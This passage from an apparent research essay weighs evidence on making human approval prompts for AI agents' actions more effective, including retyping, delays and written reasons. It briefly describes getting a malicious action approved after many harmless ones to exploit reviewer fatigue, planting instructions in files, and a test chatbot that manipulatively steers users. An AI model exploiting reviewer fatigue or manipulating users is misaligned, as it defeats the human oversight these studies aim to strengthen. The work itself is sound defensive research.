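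*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 of the 7,098 drug-interaction alerts generated for inpatients in 2020, or 92%. The two most common recorded reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) and that the doctor would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If doctors gave these reasons honestly, many of the overrides came from doctors who had read the alert and meant to act on it while still prescribing the drug. But they may not have, since a doctor in a hurry can enter any reason that dismisses the alert.

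An override rate doesn't measure how many overrides were clinically justified, just as a 97% approval rate doesn't measure how many approvals were mistakes. Someone would have to review each patient's records and judge the decision. But there are signs that doctors don't override at random. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down common painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had already used such painkillers and 4% when the patient had not. Reflexive clicking would not produce such a difference, so the doctors were evidently taking in something about the case. Some of these overrides may still have been wrong, because past use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for the patient.

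High override rates aren't inevitable. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that doctors overrode between 22% and 29% of a sample of 46,212 medication alerts, depending on the type of visit. It cites rates of 49% to 96% from other studies.

Some of the evidence that too many requests weaken human review of AI agents comes from simulation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. An automated guard chose which of 125 actions the reviewer had to see. When the guard sent every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions, even though it then let some dangerous actions pass without review. An attacker could exploit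 the reviewer's declining reliability by submitting harmless actions first. With a guard that sent most routine actions to the reviewer, a malicious action that followed 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of approval.

These numbers follow from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and no real people took part. A small amount of human evidence points in a different direction. Under one design in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, automated review cut the prompts from 18 to 10 while keeping all seven overreaching actions among them. People refused 54% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% when they saw all 18 prompts, so they didn't catch more overreach when the queue was shorter and a larger share of it was bad. Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to overload anyone, though, so this hardly refutes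 Turan's model.

### Deference to the machine's proposal

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough independent checking. It can occur even when the queue is short and errors are common. A permission prompt encourages it by showing the agent's choice before the reviewer has formed a view. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed with an AI system more often when they saw its answer first. They also cite a study of experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

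*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested deference to a language model in a university data science course. Students spent 20 minutes writing a short data analysis proposal, and GPT-4.1 then gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. Four were deliberately flawed: one brought in a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, one recommended irrelevant data, one drew an invalid conclusion from possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 81% of the sound ones and 65% of the flawed ones.

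If rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as a hit, the hit rate is 35% and the false-alarm rate is 19%. That gives a d′ of about 0.49, far below the hypothetical gate's 1.53, and a c of about 0.63. The students could barely tell good advice from bad, and they leaned towards accepting both. Fatigue and rarity cannot explain this, because there were only eight suggestions and half of them were flawed.

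Ignorance could partly explain the acceptance. A student who doesn't know the theory may not realise that the model invented it, and would accept the same suggestion from a human tutor. The experiment did not include advice from people, so it cannot show how much of the acceptance came from trust in a machine. Similarly, someone who approves a shell command they don't understand may trust the agent, or may have no way of judging the command.

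### The case for not reading

Cormac Herley, a security researcher, has argued that people who ignore security advice are often rational, because following it would burden them more than the harm it prevents. The threshold calculation supports his argument, and would support it more strongly if it counted the effort of reading each prompt.

Suppose a wrong refusal wastes five minutes and a wrong approval wastes 100 times as much, a little over eight hours. In the table, the best cutoff then saves about 1,140 of these five-minute units per 100,000 requests compared with approving everything, or about 3.4 seconds per request. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment spent a median of 16 seconds on even the barest prompt. On these assumptions, reading every prompt wastes more time than it saves, so clicking through is the right choice. Some users reason similarly. Zhong and colleagues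 describe people who turned on automatic approval and accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

The argument weakens quickly as the stakes rise. If a wrong approval does 1,000 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, equivalent to losing about two working weeks, the same review is worth nearly three minutes per request. A developer who skips a prompt saves their own time, but the loss from a leaked customer database falls mostly on the customers and the employer, so clicking through can be rational for the developer and still bad for everyone else. The calculation also assumes a fixed rate of harmful requests, but an attacker can raise that rate without warning by hiding instructions in a web page or a file.

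### Which causes a written reason could act on

Requiring a written reason could make reviewers pay more attention, since they will struggle to say anything specific about a command they haven't looked at. It could also make them less likely to defer to the agent, because they have to make their own claim instead of endorsing the agent's. They may take more care over that claim if they expect someone to check it.

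Asking for a written reason doesn't reduce the number of prompts or change the share of actions that are harmful, which is still one in 1,000. At 100 prompts a day, typing for 30 seconds on each adds 50 minutes of work, which gives people another incentive to switch the prompts off.

Better judgement would still help when harmful actions are rare. Consider a case where one action in 1,000 is harmful and approving a harmful action is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If written reasons raised d′ from 1.53 to 2.12, the best policy in this case would catch 49% of harmful actions instead of 23%, and false alarms would rise only from 1.2% to 1.6%. If a wrong refusal wastes five minutes, that improvement is worth about 6.5 seconds per request, less than most people need to type a sentence. If approving a harmful action is instead 1,000 times as bad, better judgement is worth about 45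 seconds per request, which starts to justify the time spent typing.

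## Delays and retyping that make the reviewer read the request

An approval gate can make reviewers look at a request without asking them to justify their decision, for example by keeping the "Approve" button inactive for a few seconds or requiring them to retype a detail of the request. If that were enough to make people refuse the right actions, a written reason would add little. The most detailed tests used computer security dialogs, which also ask a busy person to allow something that is usually harmless. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reports three online experiments with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

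### Software from "Miicr0s0ft"

In the first experiment, participants thought they were being paid $1 to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which said the game needed a newer version of Silverlight, a Microsoft browser add-on. After a fake download, a window that looked like part of Windows asked whether to install the software. It listed the publisher as either "Microsoft Corporation" or "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". 2,277 people reached this window, and each saw it once.

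The researchers compared 12 versions of the window. In the retyping version, the install button stayed inactive until the person typed the publisher's name into a box that did not accept pasted text. Anyone could cancel without typing.

With the plain window, 53 of 87 people installed the fake software, and 44 of those 53 could not pick out the publisher from a list afterwards. With retyping, 31 of 96 installed it, and only 8 of those 31 could not pick out the publisher. Retyping hardly affected how many people installed the genuine software, which 64 of 101 accepted with the plain window and 50 of 84 with retyping.

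The results for seven of the designs are below. Refusing the fake software counts as a hit, and refusing the genuine software counts as a false alarm. A lower c means people were more inclined to refuse.

| Window | Installed fake software | Installed it and could not name publisher | Installed genuine software | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53 of 87 | 44 | 64 of 101 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
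| Extra pop-up asking people to check the publisher | 53 of 97 | 45 | 60 of 88 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Publisher in yellow on black | 37 of 94 | 30 | 71 of 110 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| Animated highlight | 40 of 94 | 32 | 64 of 92 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Animated highlight and five-second wait | 30 of 96 | 14 | 56 of 94 | 0.73 | −0.12 |
| Swiping the mouse across the publisher's name | 31 of 86 | 22 | 50 of 90 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
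| Retyping the publisher's name | 31 of 96 | 8 | 50 of 84 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

People who saw the plain window could barely tell the fake publisher from the real one. Retyping raised d′ to 0.70, which is still low. In an experiment described earlier, people who judged an agent's everyday actions one by one reached 1.81. Each d′ in the table is uncertain by almost 0.4 in either direction, so the improvement from retyping is unlikely to be chance, but the designs that scored between 0.50 and 0.73 are too close to rank.

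Some people may have refused the genuine software because they didn't want Silverlight. That would lower d′ for every design but wouldn't favour one over another, because the researchers assigned the windows at random.

The extra pop-up did little to make people read. It showed a request to look at the publisher and closed when they clicked "OK". Of 97 people, 45 still installed the fake software and could not name its publisher. Printing the publisher's name in yellow on black worked better and took no effort from the user.

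### People who read the name and installed anyway

The people who saw the fake publisher fall into four groups, according to whether they installed the software and whether they could name the publisher.

| | Plain window | Retyping |
|---|---|---|
| Named the fake publisher and refused | 23 | 36 |
| Named the fake publisher and installed | 9 | 23 |
| Could not name it and refused | 11 | 29 |
| Could not name it and installed | 44 | 8 |
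| Total | 87 | 96 |

Making people retype the publisher's name nearly eliminated installation by those who didn't know whose software it was. Eight people still installed it after typing "Miicr0s0ft" and couldn't pick the name out of a list a few minutes later. Another 23 installed it and could identify the name afterwards.

Some of them may have been curious about what would happen. Others probably noticed the odd spelling but had a reason to dismiss it. In pilot tests, people who installed the software after spotting the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues therefore added a line to the plain window saying the software was too new for antivirus programs to recognise. Only 40 of 93 people installed the fake software, although they were no better at naming its publisher. The difference from the plain window narrowly missed statistical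 significance, but suggests correcting a mistaken belief can help where drawing attention to the name doesn't.

*Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, an earlier study of 733 people, supports the same conclusion. Redesigned warnings sometimes improved people's understanding and their motivation to act safely, but the study did not establish that people responded differently to high and low risks. Motivation seemed to predict safe choices better than understanding did.

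Someone who had to explain in writing why they trusted a publisher called "Miicr0s0ft" might have reconsidered. Or they might have written that their antivirus software would catch any problem, which would at least have shown a colleague the mistake in their reasoning.

Cancelling required no typing, so the 29 people who refused the software without being able to name the publisher could avoid the task without reading anything. They made the right choice, but a person who cancels to avoid typing would also cancel a harmless installation. Requiring a written reason only for approvals would create the same incentive to refuse.

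### When retyping puts people off harmless requests

That incentive had a much larger effect in the second experiment, in which the game requested "upgraded permissions" instead of installing software. The harmless request was to store a website cookie, and the dangerous one was for access to all files and folders on the computer. Of the 573 people who saw the request, those with the retyping version had to type out the permission before granting it.

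| Window | Granted access to all files | Granted a cookie | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41 of 81 | 47 of 82 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Animated highlight and five-second wait | 10 of 37 | 13 of 36 | 0.26 | −0.48 |
| Animated highlight and ten-second wait | 7 of 37 | 8 of 34 | 0.16 | −0.80 |
| Retyping | 2 of 28 | 7 of 30 | 0.74 | −1.10 |

Retyping cut the share of people who granted the dangerous request from 51% to 7%, but it also cut the share who granted a harmless one from 57% to 23%. People clearly became much more willing to refuse. The rise in d′, which measures how well they told dangerous requests from harmless ones, could be chance because the retyping groups were small. Of the 28 people who saw the dangerous request with retyping, everyone who granted it could say afterwards what they had granted.

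The forced waits seem to have increased refusals without improving judgement. Extending the wait from five seconds to ten reduced harmless grants about as much as dangerous ones, and Bravo-Lillo and colleagues concluded that the extra five seconds were not worthwhile. Similarly, in the first experiment, adding a five-second wait to the animated highlight more than halved the number of people who installed the fake software without being able to name its publisher, but d′ barely changed.

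Developers might not abandon harmless requests so easily. The participants lost nothing by giving up on the game, whereas a developer who refuses an agent's command may delay their own work. That makes developers more likely to finish the typing, but also to look for a way to turn off the typing requirement.

### Attention after many identical dialogs

In the first two experiments, each person saw only one dialog, but approval fatigue develops over many dialogs. In the third, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues asked people to dismiss as many copies of a dialog as they could in five minutes. Each copy had a status line showing how many they had dismissed, and only the "Yes" option worked. About halfway through, "No" became active and the status line changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The researchers counted how many of the 872 people who completed the study pressed "No" the first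 time this instruction appeared.

| Dialog | Median dialogs before the change | Pressed "No" at once | Median seconds on the first dialog | Median seconds on the last dialog before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 54 | 14% | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| Status line in yellow on black | 50 | 15% | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Animated highlight and wait | 15 | 59% | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| Swiping across the status line | 17 | 58% | 37.0 | 5.1 |
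| Retyping the status line | 6 | 73% | 57.9 | 15.9 |

The yellow-on-black text had worked well when people saw it once, but after dozens of repetitions it was no better than plain text. The designs that blocked the "Yes" option remained much more effective. Retyping had the highest rate, although its lead over swiping and the highlight with a wait could be due to chance.

People who didn't press "No" at once had to retype the status line before they could press "Yes". So about a quarter of the retyping group apparently typed an instruction to press "No" and then pressed "Yes". A few may have done so deliberately, since one participant said they continued because the task was fun. Others had probably learned to copy text without thinking about what it meant.

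Some features of the experiment favoured retyping. Retyping is slow, so that group had seen a median of only 6 dialogs before the message changed, compared with 54 in the plain group. A second plain group that saw 22 did no better than the first (13%), but no plain group was tested with 6. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues acknowledge that the retyping group also had more reason to try "No", because "Yes" meant another 16 seconds of typing. The dialogs protected nothing, so the experiment measured whether people noticed a change, not whether they could recognise a danger.

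### Whether the effect lasts

In 2014, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment with different amounts of practice, from a single dialog to two and a half minutes of dialogs (*Harder to Ignore?*). More practice cut the share of people who noticed the change in the plain dialog to about a third. It caused no decline for the two designs that forced people to interact with the text by swiping or retyping it. Bravo-Lillo's 2014 thesis, *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*, reports that noticing did decline for designs that only delayed the "Yes" option while an animation played. Those designs still did better than the plain dialog after heavy practice.

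This difference makes sense because a person can look away during a delay but has to look at a line of text each time they retype it.

Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019), in *Replication*, repeated the test with the original software and new participants, and did not fully reproduce the result for swiping. The table shows the share of people in the 2014 and 2019 tests who pressed "No" the first time the message told them to. *Replication* reports both sets of results.

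| Dialogs before the change | Plain, 2014 | Swiping, 2014 | Plain, 2019 | Swiping, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 58% | 28% | 55% |
| 3 | 40% | 58% | 22% | 44% |
| 20 | 21% | 55% | 15% | 37% |

In the replication, swiping still worked better than a plain dialog, but the share of people who noticed the change fell from 55% after one dialog to 37% after 20. Once people know the gesture, they can presumably make it without reading the words underneath.

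Busse and colleagues did not retest retyping. They report that in the 2014 data, the share of people who noticed the change with retyping rose with practice, but the typing did not get quicker and participants found it annoying. Retyping is the most durable design on the available evidence, but that evidence covers one session of about ten minutes, and no one was tested after a week of regular retyping.

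Busse and colleagues also tested whether people were more attentive when a mistake could lose them money. They told 1,236 participants to accept messages signed by the University of Bonn and refuse those from an unknown sender. Some participants earned up to 50 cents by accepting the right messages and lost whatever they had accumulated if they accepted a wrong one, though the researchers later offered everyone the full bonus. The threat of losing money reduced the rate of wrong acceptances by 12 to 14 percentage points. Swiping made little difference except among people who had first seen 20 dialogs, for whom it offset most of the harmful effect of repetition.

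Reviewers of an agent's actions rarely face such an immediate loss. Retyping could keep them looking at the request, but it doesn't make them care about the result.

### Dialogs that change their layout

Polymorphic dialogs, which change their appearance or the position of their buttons, can also disrupt automatic clicking. Their main advantage is that they can require almost no extra work. They also limited the decline in refusals in the three-week app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, which lasted much longer than any of the retyping experiments.

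In *Improving Computer-System Security with Polymorphic Warning Dialogs and Security-Conditioning Applications*, Villamarín Salomón (2009) combined changing layouts with delays and questions in Thunderbird, an email application. When someone clicked a risky attachment, a sidebar asked whether they had reasons to expect it, were merely curious or did not want to open it, with the options in a different order each time. People who were merely curious got advice on how to check the message, and the attachment stayed closed. Those who expected it got further questions, and the option to open it stayed inactive for a few seconds.

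Participants played office workers with ten unread messages, each with a Word attachment. They needed two attachments for their work, and opening any of the other eight was an unnecessary risk. They first used ordinary Thunderbird, which gave no warning about viruses. They then used the new dialogs with a second set of ten messages. People who had shown weak security habits in the first round opened significantly fewer unnecessary attachments in the second. They opened about as many necessary attachments as before and took about as long to finish.

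A better approval gate should produce this pattern, but the experiment is weak evidence for changing layouts specifically. The new dialogs also added a warning, advice and a delay, any of which could have caused the improvement. Everyone used ordinary Thunderbird first, and people selected for doing badly in one round tend to do better in the next even if nothing changes. With only two necessary attachments per round, a modest increase in wrong refusals would also have been hard to detect.

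Participants accepted fewer unnecessary attachments after they had learned how much effort the new dialogs required, so the effort may have put some people off, as typing did in the permission experiment. The dialogs also relied on people's own answers, so anyone could still open an attachment by choosing an untrue one. Villamarín Salomón considered this the main threat to the design, and a later version warned people that auditors might read their answers.

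Changing the layout of an approval gate would mainly stop reviewers from clicking from memory. If "Approve" and "Reject" swapped places at random, reviewers would have to find the right button, but they could do that without reading the command, and some would press the wrong button by mistake. Changing the appearance of the command itself might do more to get them to look at it.

### Retyping an agent's request

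Developer tools already use retyping for some destructive actions. GitHub, for instance, asks people to type a repository's name before deleting it. Retyping makes sense here because few people delete repositories often enough to resent it or get used to it. Someone who chose the deletion themselves also knows which repository they mean, so typing the name is a good check against having opened the wrong page.

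An approval gate for a coding agent differs in both respects, because the requests are frequent and the agent chose the action. A reviewer who has to type `orders_2023` can copy it from the prompt without knowing what the table contains. They would catch a mistake only if they already expected a different name.

If retyping took 16 seconds, as it did in the third experiment, 100 prompts a day would take about 27 minutes, compared with under two minutes at one second per click. A table name is quicker to type than the full sentence those participants had to copy, but reading the command also takes time. In the earlier example with one harmful action in 1,000, 16 seconds of typing would be worthwhile if a wrong approval were 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal and retyping improved judgement as much as the example assumed. It would not be worthwhile if a wrong approval were only 100 times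 as bad.

The detail the reviewer has to type also matters. "Miicr0s0ft" was visibly misspelled, so reading it carefully was enough to raise suspicion. Many agent requests contain no such clue. Typing `python3 setup.py`, for example, doesn't reveal what the script does. With the `report.csv` request in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the reviewer could retype the file name and recipient perfectly and still send the auditor the raw invoice rows. To catch the leak, they would have to ask where the file's contents came from.

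## Writing a reason before deciding

Suppose the approval gate for `report.csv` had required the reviewer to type why the file could go to the auditor. A reviewer who began to write "it only contains summary totals" might realise they had never looked inside the file. If this happens often, written reasons would improve decisions even if nobody read them. The best evidence for this benefit comes from an experiment with university students. Other designs that make people think before accepting a machine's proposal have had mixed results, and there seems to be no published test on people approving an AI agent's actions.

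### How writing could help, and how it could fail

Research on learning suggests that writing a reason before deciding could help reviewers. In self-explanation, students put their reasoning into words as they study, which helps them notice gaps in what they know and connect new information with old.

Writing a specific reason also requires knowing specific facts. A reviewer can honestly write that last night's backup of the orders table "restores cleanly on staging" only if someone has tried restoring it there. Writing "looks fine" requires no such knowledge, so this benefit depends on reviewers giving more specific reasons.

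The rival account is that people decide first and look for a justification afterwards. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, describe experiments in which serving Chinese judges were swayed by factors they should have ignored. The judges could then use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. A reviewer who has already decided to approve a command can likewise justify the approval in one sentence.

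*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) explains that courts expect written reasons to help partly through the act of writing and partly by making judges more accountable. Accountability requires a reader, so if nobody reads the reasons people give when approving an agent's actions, only the act of writing could help. Writing should not change people's decisions if they are merely justifying what they have already decided. If it makes them notice what they don't know, they should refuse more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones.

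### Eight suggestions, with a reason for each

The student experiment by Tao and colleagues tested this on AI writing advice. In one group, 65 students only had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of them deliberately flawed. Another 64, assigned at random, also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Everyone saw all eight suggestions at once and a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes.

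| Answer required | Accepted flawed suggestions | Accepted sound suggestions | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 65% | 81% | 35% | 19% | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Accept or reject, with a written reason | 41% | 86% | 59% | 14% | 1.31 | 0.43 |

As before, rejecting a flawed suggestion counts as a hit. For the students who wrote reasons, z(0.59) is about 0.23 and z(0.14) is about −1.08, so d′ is about 1.31. These values are rough because they come from each group's average rates, but the students who wrote reasons were clearly better at telling good advice from bad. The fall in c means they were also somewhat more willing to reject suggestions, but the extra rejections were of flawed ones. The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be chance.

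Students had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, so rejecting one saved them no typing. In the software-installation experiments, by contrast, people could avoid retyping by cancelling, which made the effect of retyping hard to interpret. Acceptance also fell for each of the four flawed suggestions, so the result doesn't depend on one of them being especially easy to catch.

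Ten of the students who wrote reasons (15.6%) accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 20 of those who only clicked (30.8%). That difference could be due to chance, and even if real, it would explain only about a third of the drop in acceptance of flawed suggestions. Among the remaining students, acceptance of flawed suggestions works out to about 49% for those who only clicked and 30% for those who wrote reasons.

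Another 62 students could accept all the suggestions, reject them all or accept some, as commercial writing tools tend to allow. Of these students, 32% accepted them all. Making students click on each suggestion separately therefore did almost nothing to stop them from accepting every one.

### What the students wrote

The reasons were often poor. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often gave a vague endorsement such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule without checking whether it fitted their proposal. For example, one student accepted the made-up theory because "extra evidence always nice". Some repeated the benefits that GPT-4.1 had described, especially when it recommended a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

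People other than students also use rules of thumb like these. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took citations as a sign that an AI's answer was accurate, and in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests. A reviewer who makes the same assumption about tests could write "tests pass", which is specific and true, and still approve a harmful change.

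Students who correctly rejected a suggestion did not always have correct reasons either. Only 14 of those who rejected the made-up theory mentioned that it might be false. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. A student who thinks a proposal shouldn't mention opposing evidence will reject good advice on another occasion. By contrast, most students who rejected the suggestion that drew an invalid conclusion from possible results identified the faulty logic.

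These answers make the improvement in d′ harder to explain. If writing helped mainly by exposing gaps in students' reasoning, more of the reasons should have identified the flaw. Perhaps students thought more than they wrote down, or perhaps knowing they would have to write something made them read each suggestion properly, and reading properly was enough to improve d′.

### Whether the writing or the extra time helped

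Writing reasons took longer. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 120.5 seconds with clicks and 296.6 seconds with reasons, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of writing a reason from the effect of spending more time and effort on the decision.

Time alone is probably not the whole explanation. Students who wrote reasons but accepted everything took a median of 122.6 seconds, almost exactly as long as the more selective students who only clicked. The students who wrote reasons evidently spent much of that time typing. But they may also have cared less about the exercise, so this comparison is not conclusive.

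To test the effect of time properly, Tao and colleagues suggest giving another group an equally long writing task that involves no evaluation. Retyping is close to such a task. In the software-installation experiment, it raised d′ by about 0.64, compared with about 0.82 for written reasons here. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the similar gains suggest that reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. It was also easier for retyping to help in that experiment, because people only had to spot a misspelling, whereas someone could copy the name of a made-up theory perfectly and still believe in it.

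Asking for a reason may also hint to students that something is wrong. Tao and colleagues reply that general suspicion should have made students accept fewer sound suggestions too, which did not happen. But a hint could also make students examine every suggestion more closely, which would help them tell sound suggestions from faulty ones. This possibility matters for approval gates because a hint that appears on every prompt soon stops being informative.

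The experiment covered one session in one course, with eight decisions per student, so it cannot show what happens after hundreds of prompts. Half the suggestions were flawed, but harmful requests from an agent are probably rare. The exercise was ungraded, and a bad decision could only spoil a practice proposal, not delete a database.

Even if the improvement carried over, it would not be worth the extra time on every request. An extra 22 seconds on each of 100 prompts a day adds up to about 37 minutes. The earlier example assumed that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that each wrong refusal loses five minutes. Under those assumptions, raising d′ from 0.49 to 1.31 is worth about 1.7 seconds per request if a wrong approval is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the improvement is worth nearly a minute and a half per request.

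### Judges who write before they rule

Professionals may also decide better when they write their reasons first. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) ran experiments on serving Chinese judges and gave some of them information meant to create negative feelings about a defendant. This information influenced judges significantly less if they had to write down their reasons before deciding the case than if they went straight to the decision.

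It matters whether people write the reason before or after they decide. Tao and colleagues required a reason for each decision, but students could choose first and explain afterwards. Liu's judges had to write first, which made it harder to use the reasons just to defend a ruling they had already given. They could still have decided privately before writing, as the rival account would predict, but the irrelevant information influenced them less, which suggests that many had not.

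In a second study, Liu found that a forced period of deliberation reduced bias about as much as writing reasons did, so the main benefit of writing for these judges may have been the time to think. But forced waits did not improve judgement in the permission experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues. Someone waiting for a button to become active can learn nothing new from a one-line dialog, whereas a judge can use the pause to think about the case file.

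In a third study, judges delegated the writing, much as some judges leave their opinions to law clerks, and this reinforced the bias. Software that drafts a reason for the reviewer to sign would be similar delegation at an approval gate. Liu did not test such software, but reviewers using it would no longer write the reason themselves, which seems to be what helped the judges.

These results apply only partly to approval fatigue. Liu was trying to correct the influence of feelings about a person, but someone who approves a dangerous command after 50 routine ones has usually missed something. Writing a reason would help only if it made them look at the command again.

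### Making people think without asking for a reason

Requiring a written reason is one kind of cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think for themselves before they can accept a machine's proposal. The idea comes partly from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before settling on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on a nutrition task. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which high-carbohydrate ingredient to replace, and with what. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. With one forcing design, people saw the AI's suggestion only if they asked for it. With another, they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. The third made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The researchers compared these designs with displays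 that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with having no AI at all.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people catch the AI's mistakes, but on the questions the AI got wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have done somewhat worse on the questions the AI got right. The averages imply that they chose correctly on about 67% of those questions with forcing, compared with 72% without it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes this loss.

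If departing from the AI's choice counts as refusing it, d′ is roughly 0.2 without forcing and 0.5 with it, based on these figures, while c falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. With forcing, people judged slightly better and deferred less to the AI in general. The students who wrote reasons improved more, with no apparent loss on sound suggestions, but their task was different.

People who liked and trusted a design more tended to catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. The benefit of forcing people to think also depended partly on whether they enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that among people who do, forcing raised the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose only from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both groups got much better at choosing the ingredient alone.

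Later attempts have been less successful. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence using AI recommendations. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias the recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This may be because a biased recommendation can look sensible for any single patient, and the bias becomes visible only across many cases.

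Asking people to reason in a particular way has also had limited success. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, brief instructions to focus on the evidence, or to look for facts that would disprove a theory, did not directly reduce bias among police professionals. But the instructions led participants to propose more objective next steps for the investigation. Reviewers who can only click yes or no would lose that benefit, because they could not ask for another check before deciding.

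### Questions about an AI's plan

The experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) comes closer to an approval gate because participants reviewed plans. Each of the 214 participants saw an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the five plans contained an error, such as a missing step. Participants rated how ready each plan and draft was, answered any forcing questions, rated them again and wrote feedback.

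People given the "Assumptions" design were asked what the AI had assumed at a chosen step of the plan, and could pick an answer from a menu or write their own. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose asking reviewers what assumption their approval depends on. People given the "WhatIf" design were asked to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group got both sets of questions, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

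Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, where overreliance meant accepting output that contained an error. The Assumptions group did accept the fewest faulty outputs, but it differed reliably only from the WhatIf group. Neither group differed reliably from the control group. After adjustment for individual differences and the tasks, the odds of giving accurate feedback were 55% lower in the Assumptions group than in the control group. The study therefore provides little evidence that either set of questions helps.

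The study also provides little evidence about replacing a click with a written reason, because all participants, including the control group, wrote feedback on every plan and could earn a bonus for doing it well. Extra questions may add little when people already expect to explain what is wrong. Participants rated the WhatIf questions as more helpful even though the WhatIf group accepted the most faulty outputs, so asking reviewers which design they find useful would be a poor way to choose one.

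### Typing a reply to a warning

The experiment in *AI Watchdog* compared typing with clicking. People planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at ten set points, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A separate AI monitored the conversation for manipulation. When it detected any, one group saw a prompt to reconsider, which they could dismiss. Another group had to type a reply to the same kind of prompt before continuing.

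People followed the steering 71.7% of the time with no warning, 53.7% with the dismissable prompt and 63.0% when they had to reply. Only the dismissable prompt reliably reduced compliance compared with no warning. With 30 people per group, the two prompts did not differ reliably from each other. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that requiring a reply, compared with the dismissable prompt, could have reduced compliance by at most 1 percentage point or increased it by as much as 20. A large extra benefit from typing is therefore unlikely in this setting.

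Several differences could explain why typing helped Tao's students but not these participants. The students had to justify a particular decision, whereas these participants answered a question about the conversation, and the system accepted any text. Both groups of participants that received prompts had also been warned about possible manipulation. If asking for a reason helped the students partly by hinting that something might be wrong, typing had less to add here because the warning had already given that hint.

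The interruptions were also frequent. Based on the monitor's reported error rates, people who had to reply did so about 13 times in 28 turns of conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing the replies may have taken attention that people needed for the chatbot's advice, but they did not measure attention. They also did not report whether people rejected more of the chatbot's good advice, so it is unclear from the results whether either prompt helped people tell good advice from bad.

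### The missing test on agents' actions

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to approve an agent's actions with either a click or a written reason and then compared their decisions. The student experiment has the most similar design, though the experiment on AI plans is closer in subject. Neither studied people who had to approve or reject commands while trying to get their own work done.

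Such a test would be practical, and Anthropic's tester study already had a suitable environment. An experiment would need about 130 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 28%. Comparing yes/no confirmation, retyping, a forced wait and a written reason would therefore take about 520 people, roughly half the 1,053 testers in Anthropic's study.

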